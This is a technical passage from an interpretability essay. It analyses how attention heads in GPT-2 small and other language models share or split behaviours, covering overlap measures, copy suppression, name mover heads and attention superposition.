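Same-class pairs are so rare that even the good scores in the table come with many false positives. Only 15 of the 10,296 pairs are pairs of induction heads. On PR-AUC, which penalises false positives more heavily, the Projection Kernel averaged 0.013 for outputs and 0.009 for values, compared with 0.115 for keys.

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity grouped the three name movers by their output weights much better than the Projection Kernel did, with PR-AUC scores of 0.430 and 0.461 compared with 0.002. As Yamagiwa and colleagues define them, both measures stay the same if one head's output matrix is rotated to any other part of the residual stream. Two heads with perpendicular write subspaces could therefore get a perfect score, so these results are not evidence that name movers write to the same place. Both measures also change under a change of basis inside a head. The name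 movers' output matrices evidently have something in common other than a shared write direction, perhaps the relative sizes of their columns.

### What chance predicts

An overlap score means little unless we know what score unrelated heads would get. If you choose 64 of 768 boxes at random, then choose 64 of the 768 again, the expected number of boxes chosen both times is 64 × 64 / 768, or about 5.3. Yamagiwa and colleagues show that two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have this same expected Projection Kernel. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11.

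Now suppose that two heads can both write exactly along u and are otherwise unrelated. One principal angle is zero, which contributes 1. The other 63 dimensions of each head lie at random in the remaining 767, so the expected total is

```
1 + 63² / 767 ≈ 6.2
```

This is about eight standard deviations above chance and would be easy to notice among random subspaces, but trained heads typically score higher than random subspaces do. In GPT-2 small, the average is 7.65 over all pairs of heads and all four same-type comparisons (queries, keys, values and outputs), though the average for outputs alone may differ. A pair at 6.2 would look less related than average, even though both heads can write along the direction that matters.

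The separate angles between two heads' subspaces are more informative than their sum. The closest directions in two random subspaces of this size have a cosine of roughly 0.55, so a cosine near 1 would be well above chance. But it could also reflect a direction that most heads use and that is unrelated to the behaviour.

A Projection Kernel of 0 doesn't rule out a family either. Suppose head 1 can write along e_1, head 2 can write along e_2, and their write subspaces are perpendicular, so their Projection Kernel is 0. If u lies halfway between e_1 and e_2, each head can write a vector with a component along u, so both can contribute to the behaviour. Training doesn't require a direction such as u_Paris − u_Rome to lie within one head's write subspace.

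### One direction at a time

Both problems disappear if the comparison starts from u instead of from whole subspaces. For each head, compute the effective read vector and its length:

```
‖r_h‖ = ‖(W_OV^h)ᵀ u‖
```

This length is the most that head h can write along u from a source vector of length one, if it attends fully to that source. A length of zero means the head can't write along u. Computing it for all 144 heads takes only 144 matrix-vector products.

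The length is a reasonable guide to how hard a head could push, but a head with large weights will have a long read vector for almost any u. To see whether the head favours u in particular, one can compare the length with the average over all directions:

```
preference = 768 ‖r_h‖² / ‖W_OV^h‖²
```

The average preference over all directions is 1. If a head uses its 64 write directions equally, its preference is 12 for any u inside its write subspace. The two heads that share only one direction would therefore both score 12 when u is that direction, although their Projection Kernel is only about 16% above chance. The two heads with perpendicular subspaces would both score 6 when u is halfway between them.

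When several heads have long read vectors, the angles between them help distinguish duplicate families from complementary and collective ones. The cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so even a moderate cosine is unlikely to arise by chance.

This calculation still doesn't account for where the heads attend. It also treats every source direction as equally common. Replacing ‖r_h‖ with the square root of r_hᵀ Σ r_h, the typical size of r_h · x on real text, fixes this second problem. A head with a long read vector may write very little along u because the direction it reads almost never appears.

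Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how much of each token's unembedding vector lies in a head's write subspace. For head 6 in layer 10, many of the top tokens were about politics. But when they examined what the heads wrote on a large collection of web text, they found no meaningful pattern. They suggest that most contexts are unrelated to a head's top tokens, and that carefully designed prompts might give clearer results.

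The approach also requires a vector u. A behaviour with two candidate answers provides one, but a researcher exploring a head without a behaviour in mind might use the singular vectors of its weight matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, on how well such vectors match feature directions, but that study concerns QK matrices, and the same may not hold for OV matrices.

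### How much room the heads have

Some overlap between heads is unavoidable. In GPT-2 small, the twelve heads of one layer could just fit into the residual stream with perpendicular write subspaces, but all 144 heads, with their 9,216 write dimensions, could not. One can work out how much they must overlap. Adding up the Projection Kernel over all ordered pairs of heads, including each head with itself, gives the squared norm of the sum of their projection matrices. That is smallest when the sum covers the stream evenly:

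```
Σ_h Σ_h′ PK(h, h′) ≥ 9216² / 768 = 110,592
```

Each head's overlap with itself is 64. Subtracting these 144 terms from the total and dividing by the 20,592 ordered pairs of different heads leaves an average of at least 4.9, compared with 5.3 for random subspaces. Training therefore can't push the average overlap across the whole model far below chance. If every layer divided the stream perfectly among its own heads, pairs from different layers would average 64²/768, which is exactly chance. So an overlap of about 5 between heads in different layers is not evidence that they share a function.

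Within a layer, perpendicular subspaces are possible, and the question is whether trained models have them. One indirect piece of evidence comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They measured how many dimensions attention layers really use, by the effective rank of the outputs. To compute this, collect many output vectors, subtract their mean and find the singular values σ_k, which measure the spread along each independent direction. Then

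```
p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j
effective rank = exp( −Σ_k p_k ln p_k )
```

If all the singular values are equal, the effective rank is the full number of dimensions. If one dominates, it is close to 1.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the model's width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found the same gap in models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 families. They also deleted the attention output in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and restored it one singular direction at a time. Restoring the top 39.1% of dimensions was enough to undo over 99% of the damage to the model's predictions. The same recovery took 95.3% of dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

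To find the source of the low rank, they separated the mixed value vectors from the output matrix. Let z be the stacked value vectors of all heads in the layer, and W_O the full output matrix. For any unit direction e in the stream,

```
variance of the output along e = ‖v‖² × (variance of z along v/‖v‖),   v = W_Oᵀ e
```

The first factor depends on how much the output matrix amplifies or shrinks what the heads have gathered, and the second depends on what they have gathered. In the strongest output directions, the spread mostly follows the spread of z. In the weakest ones, the output matrix causes most of the decline, so it compresses the heads' results further as it writes them.

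Wang and colleagues suggest, only as an intuitive explanation, that the heads' write subspaces overlap. They tie this to attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer has more attention features than heads and spreads them across its heads. Overlap would lower the effective rank, but the same figure could arise without it. If twelve heads had perpendicular write subspaces, and each used 38 of its 64 dimensions equally and the other 26 not at all, the effective rank would be 12 × 38 = 456, or 59% of 768.

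A high effective rank wouldn't rule out a shared direction either. Suppose all twelve heads can write along u, and each also writes to 63 dimensions that no other head uses. Together they cover 12 × 63 + 1 = 757 dimensions, or 98.6% of the stream. A family that includes every head in the layer could therefore reduce the total by only 11 dimensions. The 60% figure is consistent with much more sharing than that, but effective rank is too coarse to detect a family that writes along one direction.

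### Value weights shared by design

In GPT-2 small, any similarity between two heads' value matrices is a product of training. Grouped-query attention makes the heads in a group share one value matrix, to save memory when the model generates text. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes the design as "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models, and *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) gives the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families as examples.

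The effective read vector of a head in such a group is

```
r_h = W_Vᵀ (W_O^h)ᵀ u
```

with one W_V for the whole group. All the read vectors lie in the same small subspace, but they need not be parallel, since each head's own output matrix selects a different combination of the shared value coordinates. A group can therefore contain duplicate heads, complementary heads, or heads with nothing in common along u. Chance agreement is also higher. With 64-number value vectors, and a W_V that treats its read directions about equally, the cosine of two unrelated read vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.125, compared with 0.036 for unrestricted vectors.

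The grouping can distort overlap statistics. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied the Projection Kernel to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which has 14 query heads and two key-value heads per layer, by copying each group's shared weights to all of its query heads. Any two heads in a group then get the maximum score of 64 for values. For values, the PR-AUC for induction heads was 0.145, compared with 0.009 in GPT-2 small, which looks like a large improvement.

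But the ties alone can account for nearly all of the score. The model has 1,008 pairs of heads with identical value weights, including ten of the 36 pairs of induction heads. All 1,008 tie for first place, which gives a recall of 28% at a precision of about 1%. A straight line from the usual start of the precision-recall curve (precision 1, recall 0) to that point already has an area of 0.14 under it. The score reflects which heads the designers grouped together and a convention for drawing the curve, and gives no evidence that training made these heads alike.

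Other designs share more. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer use a single set of keys and values, so they all have the same read subspace. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek's models use, works differently. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the layer first compresses each source vector into one short latent vector, then rebuilds the keys and values from that:

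```
c = W_DKV x,    K = W_UK c,    V = W_UV c
```

Each head has its own part of W_UV, so the heads' read subspaces can differ, but they all lie inside the space that W_DKV preserves. The chance baseline must therefore be raised. In a 768-wide model with a 256-number latent vector, two unrelated 64-dimensional read subspaces would be expected to score about 64²/256 = 16, three times the usual value. The same correction applies to any scheme that passes all values through a shared low-rank matrix.

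This kind of sharing may also affect where related heads form. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the induction heads of one latent-attention model were all in layer 12, whereas standard models have them in several layers. The paper's explanation is that induction heads need matching keys and values, which are easier to get from a single layer's latent vector. This is only a hypothesis, and differences in training could also explain the result.

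### Does sharing values concentrate a circuit?

If one set of value weights serves several heads, a behaviour might depend on fewer components. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, looked for this effect in three Pythia models, which have standard attention, and three Qwen2.5 models, which have grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, induction on random repeated tokens, and recall of simple facts such as capital cities. For each model and task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the performance. The factual-recall column uses only facts that all three models in a family knew.

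| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 (no working induction) | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts concentration better than model size does, and suggests that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to interpret than researchers assume. The counts are consistently lower for Qwen2.5. But the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and Venkatesh used a different prompt format for each in the factual task. As Venkatesh acknowledges, isolating the effect of attention design would require models that differ only in that respect.

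It is also unclear whether Venkatesh removed query heads or key-value heads. Software can intervene on one query head at a time even in a grouped model, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does by replacing each head's mixed value vector just before its output matrix. Venkatesh numbers the most important heads as query heads, but describes the procedure as zeroing values and explains the results by the removal of key-value heads. Removing one key-value head in these models disables six or seven query heads. Six such removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B would disable 36 query heads, more than the 22 that had to be removed from Pythia-1.4B for the same task, and the apparent difference in induction would disappear.

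The factual-recall results also differ between the text and the table. The text gives eight removals for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the table has one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the text attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy to removing one key-value head in the first layer, while the table attributes it to removing every head in that layer.

The location of the critical heads suggests another explanation. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both indirect objects and factual recall is in the first layer, and all later layers depend on its output. Removing such a head could disrupt the model's general text processing even if the head has no specific role in either task. Venkatesh's control for the indirect-object task removed a random head from the middle of the model and did no damage, but it can't rule this out. A better control would remove other heads from the first layer and test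 the model on unrelated tasks.

Even if one key-value head were essential, the behaviour would not necessarily be local to a single query head. Each query head that uses it has its own attention pattern and output matrix, and any number of these query heads could write along u.

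## Single heads that explain a behaviour, and heads that repeat each other

A head's weights show what it can write. For head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7, counting both from zero), researchers have also checked this against what the head does write on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes the head's main role across a large collection of web pages, and is the best case for explaining a behaviour by one head's OV weights. The same model also contains a group of heads that copy names, which is one of the clearest cases against explaining a behaviour this way.

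### Copy suppression in L10H7

Words that have already appeared in a text are likely to appear again, but parts of a language model predict these repeats too strongly. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components of GPT-2 small predict "love". Head L10H7 then attends to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most, and 80% of the sample fitted this description.

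To test whether the head's weights produce the effect, they computed what L10H7 would do to every logit for every possible source token:

```
M = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)
```

The formula maps a token's embedding through the first layer's MLP (MLP₀) and the head's OV circuit to the logits. Column i of M lists what the head adds to each token's logit if it attends only to token i and the source position contains information about that token alone. The diagonal entry is the effect of token i on its own logit. A head that copies has large positive entries on the diagonal, and a head that suppresses copying has large negative ones.

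The first MLP is in the formula because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify a token mainly from that MLP's output. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. A column has about 50,000 entries, so chance would give 0.02%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

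A real source position also contains information about the surrounding text, so the matrix might not describe how the head behaves on real text. McDougall and colleagues therefore collected cases from web text in which L10H7 gave a source token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of them, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most. It was often in the ten but not first, and in 90% of those cases the first was a closely related token, such as "prison" when the source was "prisons". So the matrix predicts fairly well what the head writes on real text, although the head suppresses a small cluster of related words rather than a single token.

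To explain the attention pattern, McDougall and colleagues built a similar matrix for the QK circuit, using the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query and the first MLP's output for a source token as the key. The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72% of rows, so the head attends most to an earlier occurrence of whatever the model is predicting. This explanation is less complete than the one for the OV circuit. When they recomputed the attention scores using only the directions of the predicted tokens, they recovered 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for each token, raised this to 61%.

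### How much of the head the account explains

A description can be true and still leave out most of what a head does. To measure the remainder, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything from L10H7 except copy suppression. They made two cuts:

- From each source token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lies along that token's own unembedding vector, and only where it was negative.
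- They replaced the output from most source tokens with an average, sparing only the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point.

They then compared the damage with the damage from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

```
share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed
```

Each D is an average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the original ones. For example, if removing the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, copy suppression would account for 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9%. The first cut alone, which concerns the OV circuit, preserved 81.1% of the effect, and the second alone preserved 95.2%.

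The account explained 82% of the average change in loss, but only 45% of the average size of the change, which ignores whether the head helped or hurt. The result depends on the measure partly because changing the probability of a very unlikely token can alter the loss a lot, if that token turns out to be correct, while hardly affecting the KL divergence.

L10H7's score of 76.9% is also less impressive because the baseline is high. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same cuts to the other heads in the last three layers, more than half of the effect survived for many of them, including heads that nobody believes to be copy suppressors. L10H7 still had the highest score, so the account does fit it best.

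### How much of the behaviour the head explains

The 76.9% measures how much of L10H7's effect is copy suppression. Even a score of 100% would not show that copy suppression is local to L10H7. That depends on how much of the model's copy suppression comes from L10H7, and a head that does nothing else could still contribute only a tenth of it.

GPT-2 small has a second strong copy suppressor, L11H10, in the next layer. Once L10H7 has suppressed a token, the model predicts it less, so L11H10 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss passes through L11H10.

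*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) directly compares L10H7 and L11H10 on a task where the prompt contains a false statement, and the model can either repeat it or recall the true fact. L10H7 made 33% of the total contribution from heads that opposed the false answer, and L11H10 made 37%. Removing both heads reduced the rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. L10H7 is therefore not the largest contributor on this task, and the behaviour is far from meeting the definition of head-local.

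Other models have copy suppressors too. In GPT-2 medium, McDougall and colleagues' attention test identified two of the three heads that write most strongly against the correct name in the indirect object task. They found weaker examples in the Pythia models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looks for the head that does most to suppress the repeated name in each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It replaces one head at a time with its average output and selects the head whose replacement most weakens the preference for the correct name. The selected heads (L8H9, L12H12 and L11H0) gave the repeated name 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention on average. But this procedure selects one head per model even if several heads suppress the name, so it can't show that the runner-up was unimportant.

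Gemma 3-12B, a larger and more recent model, offers some evidence of how widely suppression can spread. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines five of its heads that seemed to suppress the answer the model would have given without the negation. Restoring all five to their outputs from the version without negation shifted the gap between the two answers by 21.4% on a normalised scale, against an average of 2.1% for random sets of five heads from the same layers. The five heads clearly matter, but most of the gap remained. The study does not assume that all five have the same role. In the smaller Gemma 3-4B, the corresponding figures were 29.5% and 12.0%, so the chosen heads stood out less.

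### Three heads that copy the same name

The indirect object task raises the same problem with several heads, all of which have readable OV circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed 26 heads and supplied most of the labels that Yamagiwa and colleagues later used to test their overlap measure. In a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave a bag to", the natural write direction is u_Anna − u_Tom. GPT-2 small favoured the correct name by an average of 3.56 logits across 100,000 prompts.

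Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that affect this difference directly. Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, had a large positive effect. They attend mainly to "Anna", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more attention they give a name, the more they write in its direction. Wang and colleagues called them name movers.

To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the percentage of cases in which the same name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

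Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, had a large negative effect. They also attend to "Anna", but they lower its logit. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative name movers might reduce the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. On these prompts the heads appear to work against the task. McDougall and colleagues later identified them as copy suppressors, and only the study of ordinary text showed that lowering the logit of "Anna" was one instance of a general role.

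Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from similar prompts about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their contributions in response, a form of self-repair, and L10H7 even switched from opposing the correct name to supporting it. Wang and colleagues chose eight of the heads that compensated and named them backup name movers. Before the removal, these heads had only small direct effects, and they did not all behave alike:

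- Four (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) behaved much like name movers.
- Two (L10H2 and L11H9) attended equally to both names and copied both.
- One (L11H2) attended more to the first "Tom" and copied that.
- One (L9H7) attended to the second "Tom" and wrote against that name.

The choice of eight was somewhat arbitrary, since it depended on a threshold of 2% for the size of the effect.

On an unaltered run, the name movers are the three heads that make the largest positive contributions to the logit difference. The drop of only 5% shows that the model can do the task without them, but it doesn't measure their share of the logit difference on an unaltered run.

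### Which kind of family this is

The preference for "Anna" is plainly not head-local. Three heads write substantially in favour of the name, and two write substantially against it.

The name movers are closest to a duplicate family. Each raises the logit of the name it reads at the source, so along u_Anna − u_Tom their effective read vectors should all give a positive result for "Anna" and a negative one for "Tom". But the copy score doesn't establish that these vectors are parallel. One head could recognise "Anna" from the spelling of the token and another from associated features such as gender, and both could score above 95%. The two heads would then be complementary on more varied prompts. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, and they note that heads are more likely to look redundant on a narrow task than on all of the training text.

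The negative name movers don't fit the duplicate pattern, which requires every head to push the same way. Each still has a sensible description of its own, so adding them makes the group a complementary family with a core of near-duplicates. The backup heads contribute little on an unaltered run and hardly count as members until someone removes the others. The group doesn't have to be classed as a collective family, since a researcher can describe each of the main heads alone.

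Matching the model's total output doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads. Wang and colleagues' full circuit came within 0.46 of the model's average logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit came within 0.1, even though it left out all the negative and backup heads, including two major contributors. Its faults appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed further heads from both the circuit and the model, and their outputs no longer matched. Even the full circuit failed the hardest version of that test, with gaps of up to 3.09 logits.

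The exchange argument also applies here, at least approximately. L9H6 and L9H9 are in the same layer and attend mostly to the same name. The same is true of L10H0, a copier, and L10H7, a suppressor. To the extent that their attention patterns agree on these prompts, one could weaken L10H0's copying and L10H7's suppression by the same amount with little effect on the answers. Their behaviour on other text distinguishes the two heads, since L10H7 attends there to tokens the model is already predicting.

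*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a purer example in a small sorting model, where a copying head and a suppressing head attend to the same tokens. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to what the copying head has written, unlike L10H7, which can respond to the name movers in layer 9. The suppressing head seems to slightly adjust the effect of the dominant copying head. If the two attention patterns matched exactly, one head with the sum of the two OV matrices could replace both, provided the sum was within the rank limit.

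How the group is classified can also depend on the write direction. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task with six names. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about one half. With two heads and the same number of parameters, it was always right. One head mostly raised both names, and the other mostly raised the correct name and lowered the incorrect one:

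```
head 1:   correct + incorrect
head 2:   correct − incorrect
sum:      2 × correct
```

If we measure the correct name's logit, both heads contribute and form a complementary family. If we measure the difference between the two names' logits, head 1 contributes nothing because it raises both equally, so the behaviour is local to head 2. This is idealised, because Adhikari found that head 2 also wrote partly in the direction of the sum. But anyone who reports that a behaviour is local or shared should say whether they measured one logit or a difference.

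The GPT-2 name movers also act outside the indirect object task. On the prompts with false statements, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* finds that L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly promote copying the false answer. The first three are the name movers, and L10H10 is a backup name mover. The heads therefore appear to share a general copying role, which would explain why they write along the same direction whenever a prompt leads them to attend to the same token.

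### One head with several behaviours

A whole head is sometimes too large a unit for explaining a behaviour, though the question so far has been whether one head is enough. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads over a wide range of text and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. One example is an early-layer head that earlier work had linked to line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the length of the current line.

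On general text, the same head does two other things. The model's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends from later parts of long words to earlier ones, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. They are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated, but they have not yet done the most direct test, which is to build three simpler heads and check that together they reproduce the original.

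A head's OV matrix can write along many independent directions. The head can write about years along one and about line length along another, and later components can read the two separately. A single MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore have several functions without any attention superposition, but they have not determined whether other heads share the work of this one.

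The question of locality has to be asked separately for each of this head's three behaviours. The line-width behaviour depends on character-counting heads in the previous layer and on other heads that track line width. The year behaviour might depend on this head alone. Even a correct description of one behaviour can miss its limits. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent in their earlier examples.

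Conversely, one function can look like many. Another head in Haiku 3.5 was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. On general text, it also picked out the relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. In every example, its OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the attended position, but different features were active in its QK circuit in each setting.

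These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps many of them close together, as if they all meant "this is the relevant content". Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

A third head divides the work between its two circuits in the same way. Its QK circuit alone handles the rhyme, making "gleam" attend to the line break after "dream". Its OV circuit then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would copy a token.

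Different behaviours can use the same kind of OV circuit, so a readable OV matrix often fails to identify the behaviour. The name movers, the answer-selection head and the rhyming head all copy what they attend to. A researcher who finds a large positive diagonal in an OV matrix can conclude that the head copies, but not whether it copies names, answers or line breaks.

Narrow prompts can also mislead about the QK circuit. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each named a country and listed four of its cities and one foreign city. In 98% of them, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other cities. On general text the same head was much harder to understand, and some of its strongest examples didn't involve places.

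### Singular directions within a head

Splitting a head by hand, as with the years and line breaks, works only when its behaviours are easy to recognise. Ahmad and colleagues split the heads of GPT-2 small more systematically. They broke each head's QK and OV matrices into singular directions and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction. They chose weights that kept the model's predictions close to the original while discarding as many directions as possible.

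On the indirect object task, a reduced model that kept about 9% of the directions gave the same answer as the original 77% of the time. In the name mover head L9H6, one direction separated names from actions, another gave names high scores wherever they appeared, and a third responded to the first token of the text.

These results do not clearly show that the head has several functions, because all three directions belong to the QK circuit. The sum of their scores determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit then copies the attended name as before. The directions could as easily be three parts of one function as three separate functions. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the model's real subroutines and have not fully established what each direction causes.

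Their pronoun results are more informative about OV circuits. The prompts have the form "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". In several heads, an OV direction raised a recognisable set of pronouns. The table gives the average activation of five such directions, which measures how strongly the head's input drives them. Multiplying the difference in average activation between the two kinds of prompt by the singular value gives the change in what the head writes.

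| Head | Words raised | Singular value | Activation, "he" prompts | Activation, "she" prompts | Change in write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H7 | his, he | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 |
| L11H8 | his, him | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 3.6 |
| L10H9 | her, she | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 |
| L10H9 (second direction) | her, herself | 7.87 | −0.241 | 0.512 | 5.9 |
| L11H7 | herself, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 |

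The first three heads in the table all change what they write according to the person's gender, so a family of heads shares this behaviour too. L9H7 has another direction for "they" and "their", so it can write more than one thing even among pronouns.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the directions by swapping each activation for its average on prompts of the other gender. On "he" prompts, this changed the model's answer to "she" in 83.5% of the cases where it had originally answered "he". Swapping only the masculine directions changed 8.9%. On "she" prompts, the reverse swap of all the directions changed only 4.7%. Swapping all the directions reached 100% on both kinds of prompt only when the effect was multiplied, by two for "he" prompts and by five for "she" prompts. The directions clearly influence the choice of pronoun, but without this multiplication they don't fully control it.

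### What a readable OV matrix establishes

L11H7, the last head in the table, has the most readable OV direction of the five. Its singular value is more than twice that of any other, and the words it raises are feminine. But the head writes with almost the same strength for David as for Mary, so it can't be what distinguishes them, and Ahmad and colleagues' method gave it a weight of almost zero. A researcher who looked only at the model's weights might well mistake it for the source of the model's ability to say "she" after "Mary".

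That weight also does not mean that removing the direction would be harmless. Their method replaces the activation of a discarded direction with its value on a contrasting prompt. For L11H7 the two values are nearly equal, so the replacement changes almost nothing and a steady push towards feminine words remains. Deleting the direction would remove that push, and could well shift the balance between "he" and "she" on every prompt.

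A readable OV matrix therefore shows what a head will write if it attends to a given source. For L10H7, this prediction held in most cases on real text, which is good evidence about the head. To know whether a behaviour depends on the head, we also need to know where the head attends, whether its output changes with the information that matters for the behaviour, and what the other heads write along the same direction. For example, L9H6 has a copy score above 95%, but GPT-2 small can still name the right person without it and the other two name movers.

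## Behaviours spread over several heads

Each of the three name movers in GPT-2 small has an OV circuit that can be understood on its own. But a layer can also store its rules so that no head contains a complete one. An attention feature is a rule for where to attend, what to read there, and what to write. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a layer has more attention features than heads and spreads them across its heads.

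*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, Goodfire) reserves the term "superposition" for a layer that implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. It calls the more general case "distributed computation". Two heads that share one job don't meet the definition of superposition, because there are fewer computations than heads. In either case, a single head's OV weights are an incomplete explanation of the behaviour.

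### Three rules on two heads

Elhage and colleagues' rules for "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are hard to implement together in one head because they share the source token "keep" but need different outputs. Greenspan and Wynroe, in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, call such rules OV-incoherent. They point out that if a layer has more of these rules for one source token than it has heads, the rules can't each have their own head.

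It may still be able to store them all. Suppose we add a third rule, "keep … on track", to a layer with two heads. When head 1 attends fully to "keep", it adds 2 to the logit of "mind", −1 to "bay" and 1 to "track". Head 2 adds −1, 2 and 1 to the same three logits. A head that does not attend to "keep" attends to the start of the text and writes nothing.

| Current token | Attention to "keep", heads 1 and 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "track" |
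|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 and 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| at | 0 and 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| on | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correct word always has the highest logit, by a margin of one, and larger OV weights would widen that margin. But neither head contains the third rule. After "on", head 1's output scores "mind" above "track". However, head 1 also cancels part of what head 2 writes, so without head 1 the answer would be "bay".

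More rules fit if the attention weights take intermediate values. Suppose each destination's two attention weights are the coordinates of a point on a quarter circle of radius 1, and each word's logit is the dot product of its own point with the current destination's point. The correct word's logit is then 1, and the next-highest logit is the cosine of the angle between the two words' points. The gap between these logits is 0.29 with three evenly spaced rules and 0.076 with five. The five-rule layer therefore needs OV weights nearly four times as large to produce the same gap, and small errors in attention do more harm.

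Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built a toy model of this kind for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as five known attention features in superposition over two heads.

The general form is simple. Let feature f read along v_f and write along w_f, and let a_fh be its weight in head h. Then

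```
W_OV^h = Σ_f a_fh w_f v_fᵀ

layer's output at i = Σ_f w_f Σ_j (Σ_h a_fh A^h_ij) (v_f · x_j)
```

The inner sum over heads gives each feature its own attention pattern. In the example, "track" uses A¹ + A², "mind" uses 2A¹ − A², and "bay" uses 2A² − A¹. A layer can form any number of such combinations, but they all combine the same few head patterns, so it can't give a feature a pattern unrelated to its heads' patterns this way.

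### Is the crowding necessary?

OV-incoherent rules nearly force a model with too few heads to use superposition, so they show that superposition is possible but not that a model would use it when it had an alternative. Greenspan and Wynroe's OV-coherent version removes some of this pressure because its rules differ in their source tokens, which one head's OV circuit can in principle distinguish.

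A narrow head can still lack the room that wider heads have to store several rules separately. If a value vector has only one number, the head can write only multiples of a single vector, whatever it reads. The table would then apply equally well to three source tokens, with the value each head reads replacing its attention weight.

In a comment on Greenspan and Wynroe's post, one of the two reported that a two-head model still used the shared solution even when each head had four or more dimensions, although a commenter had outlined a simpler solution. The same author was "a lot less impressed" by the work in retrospect, but still found some of the model's behaviour interesting.

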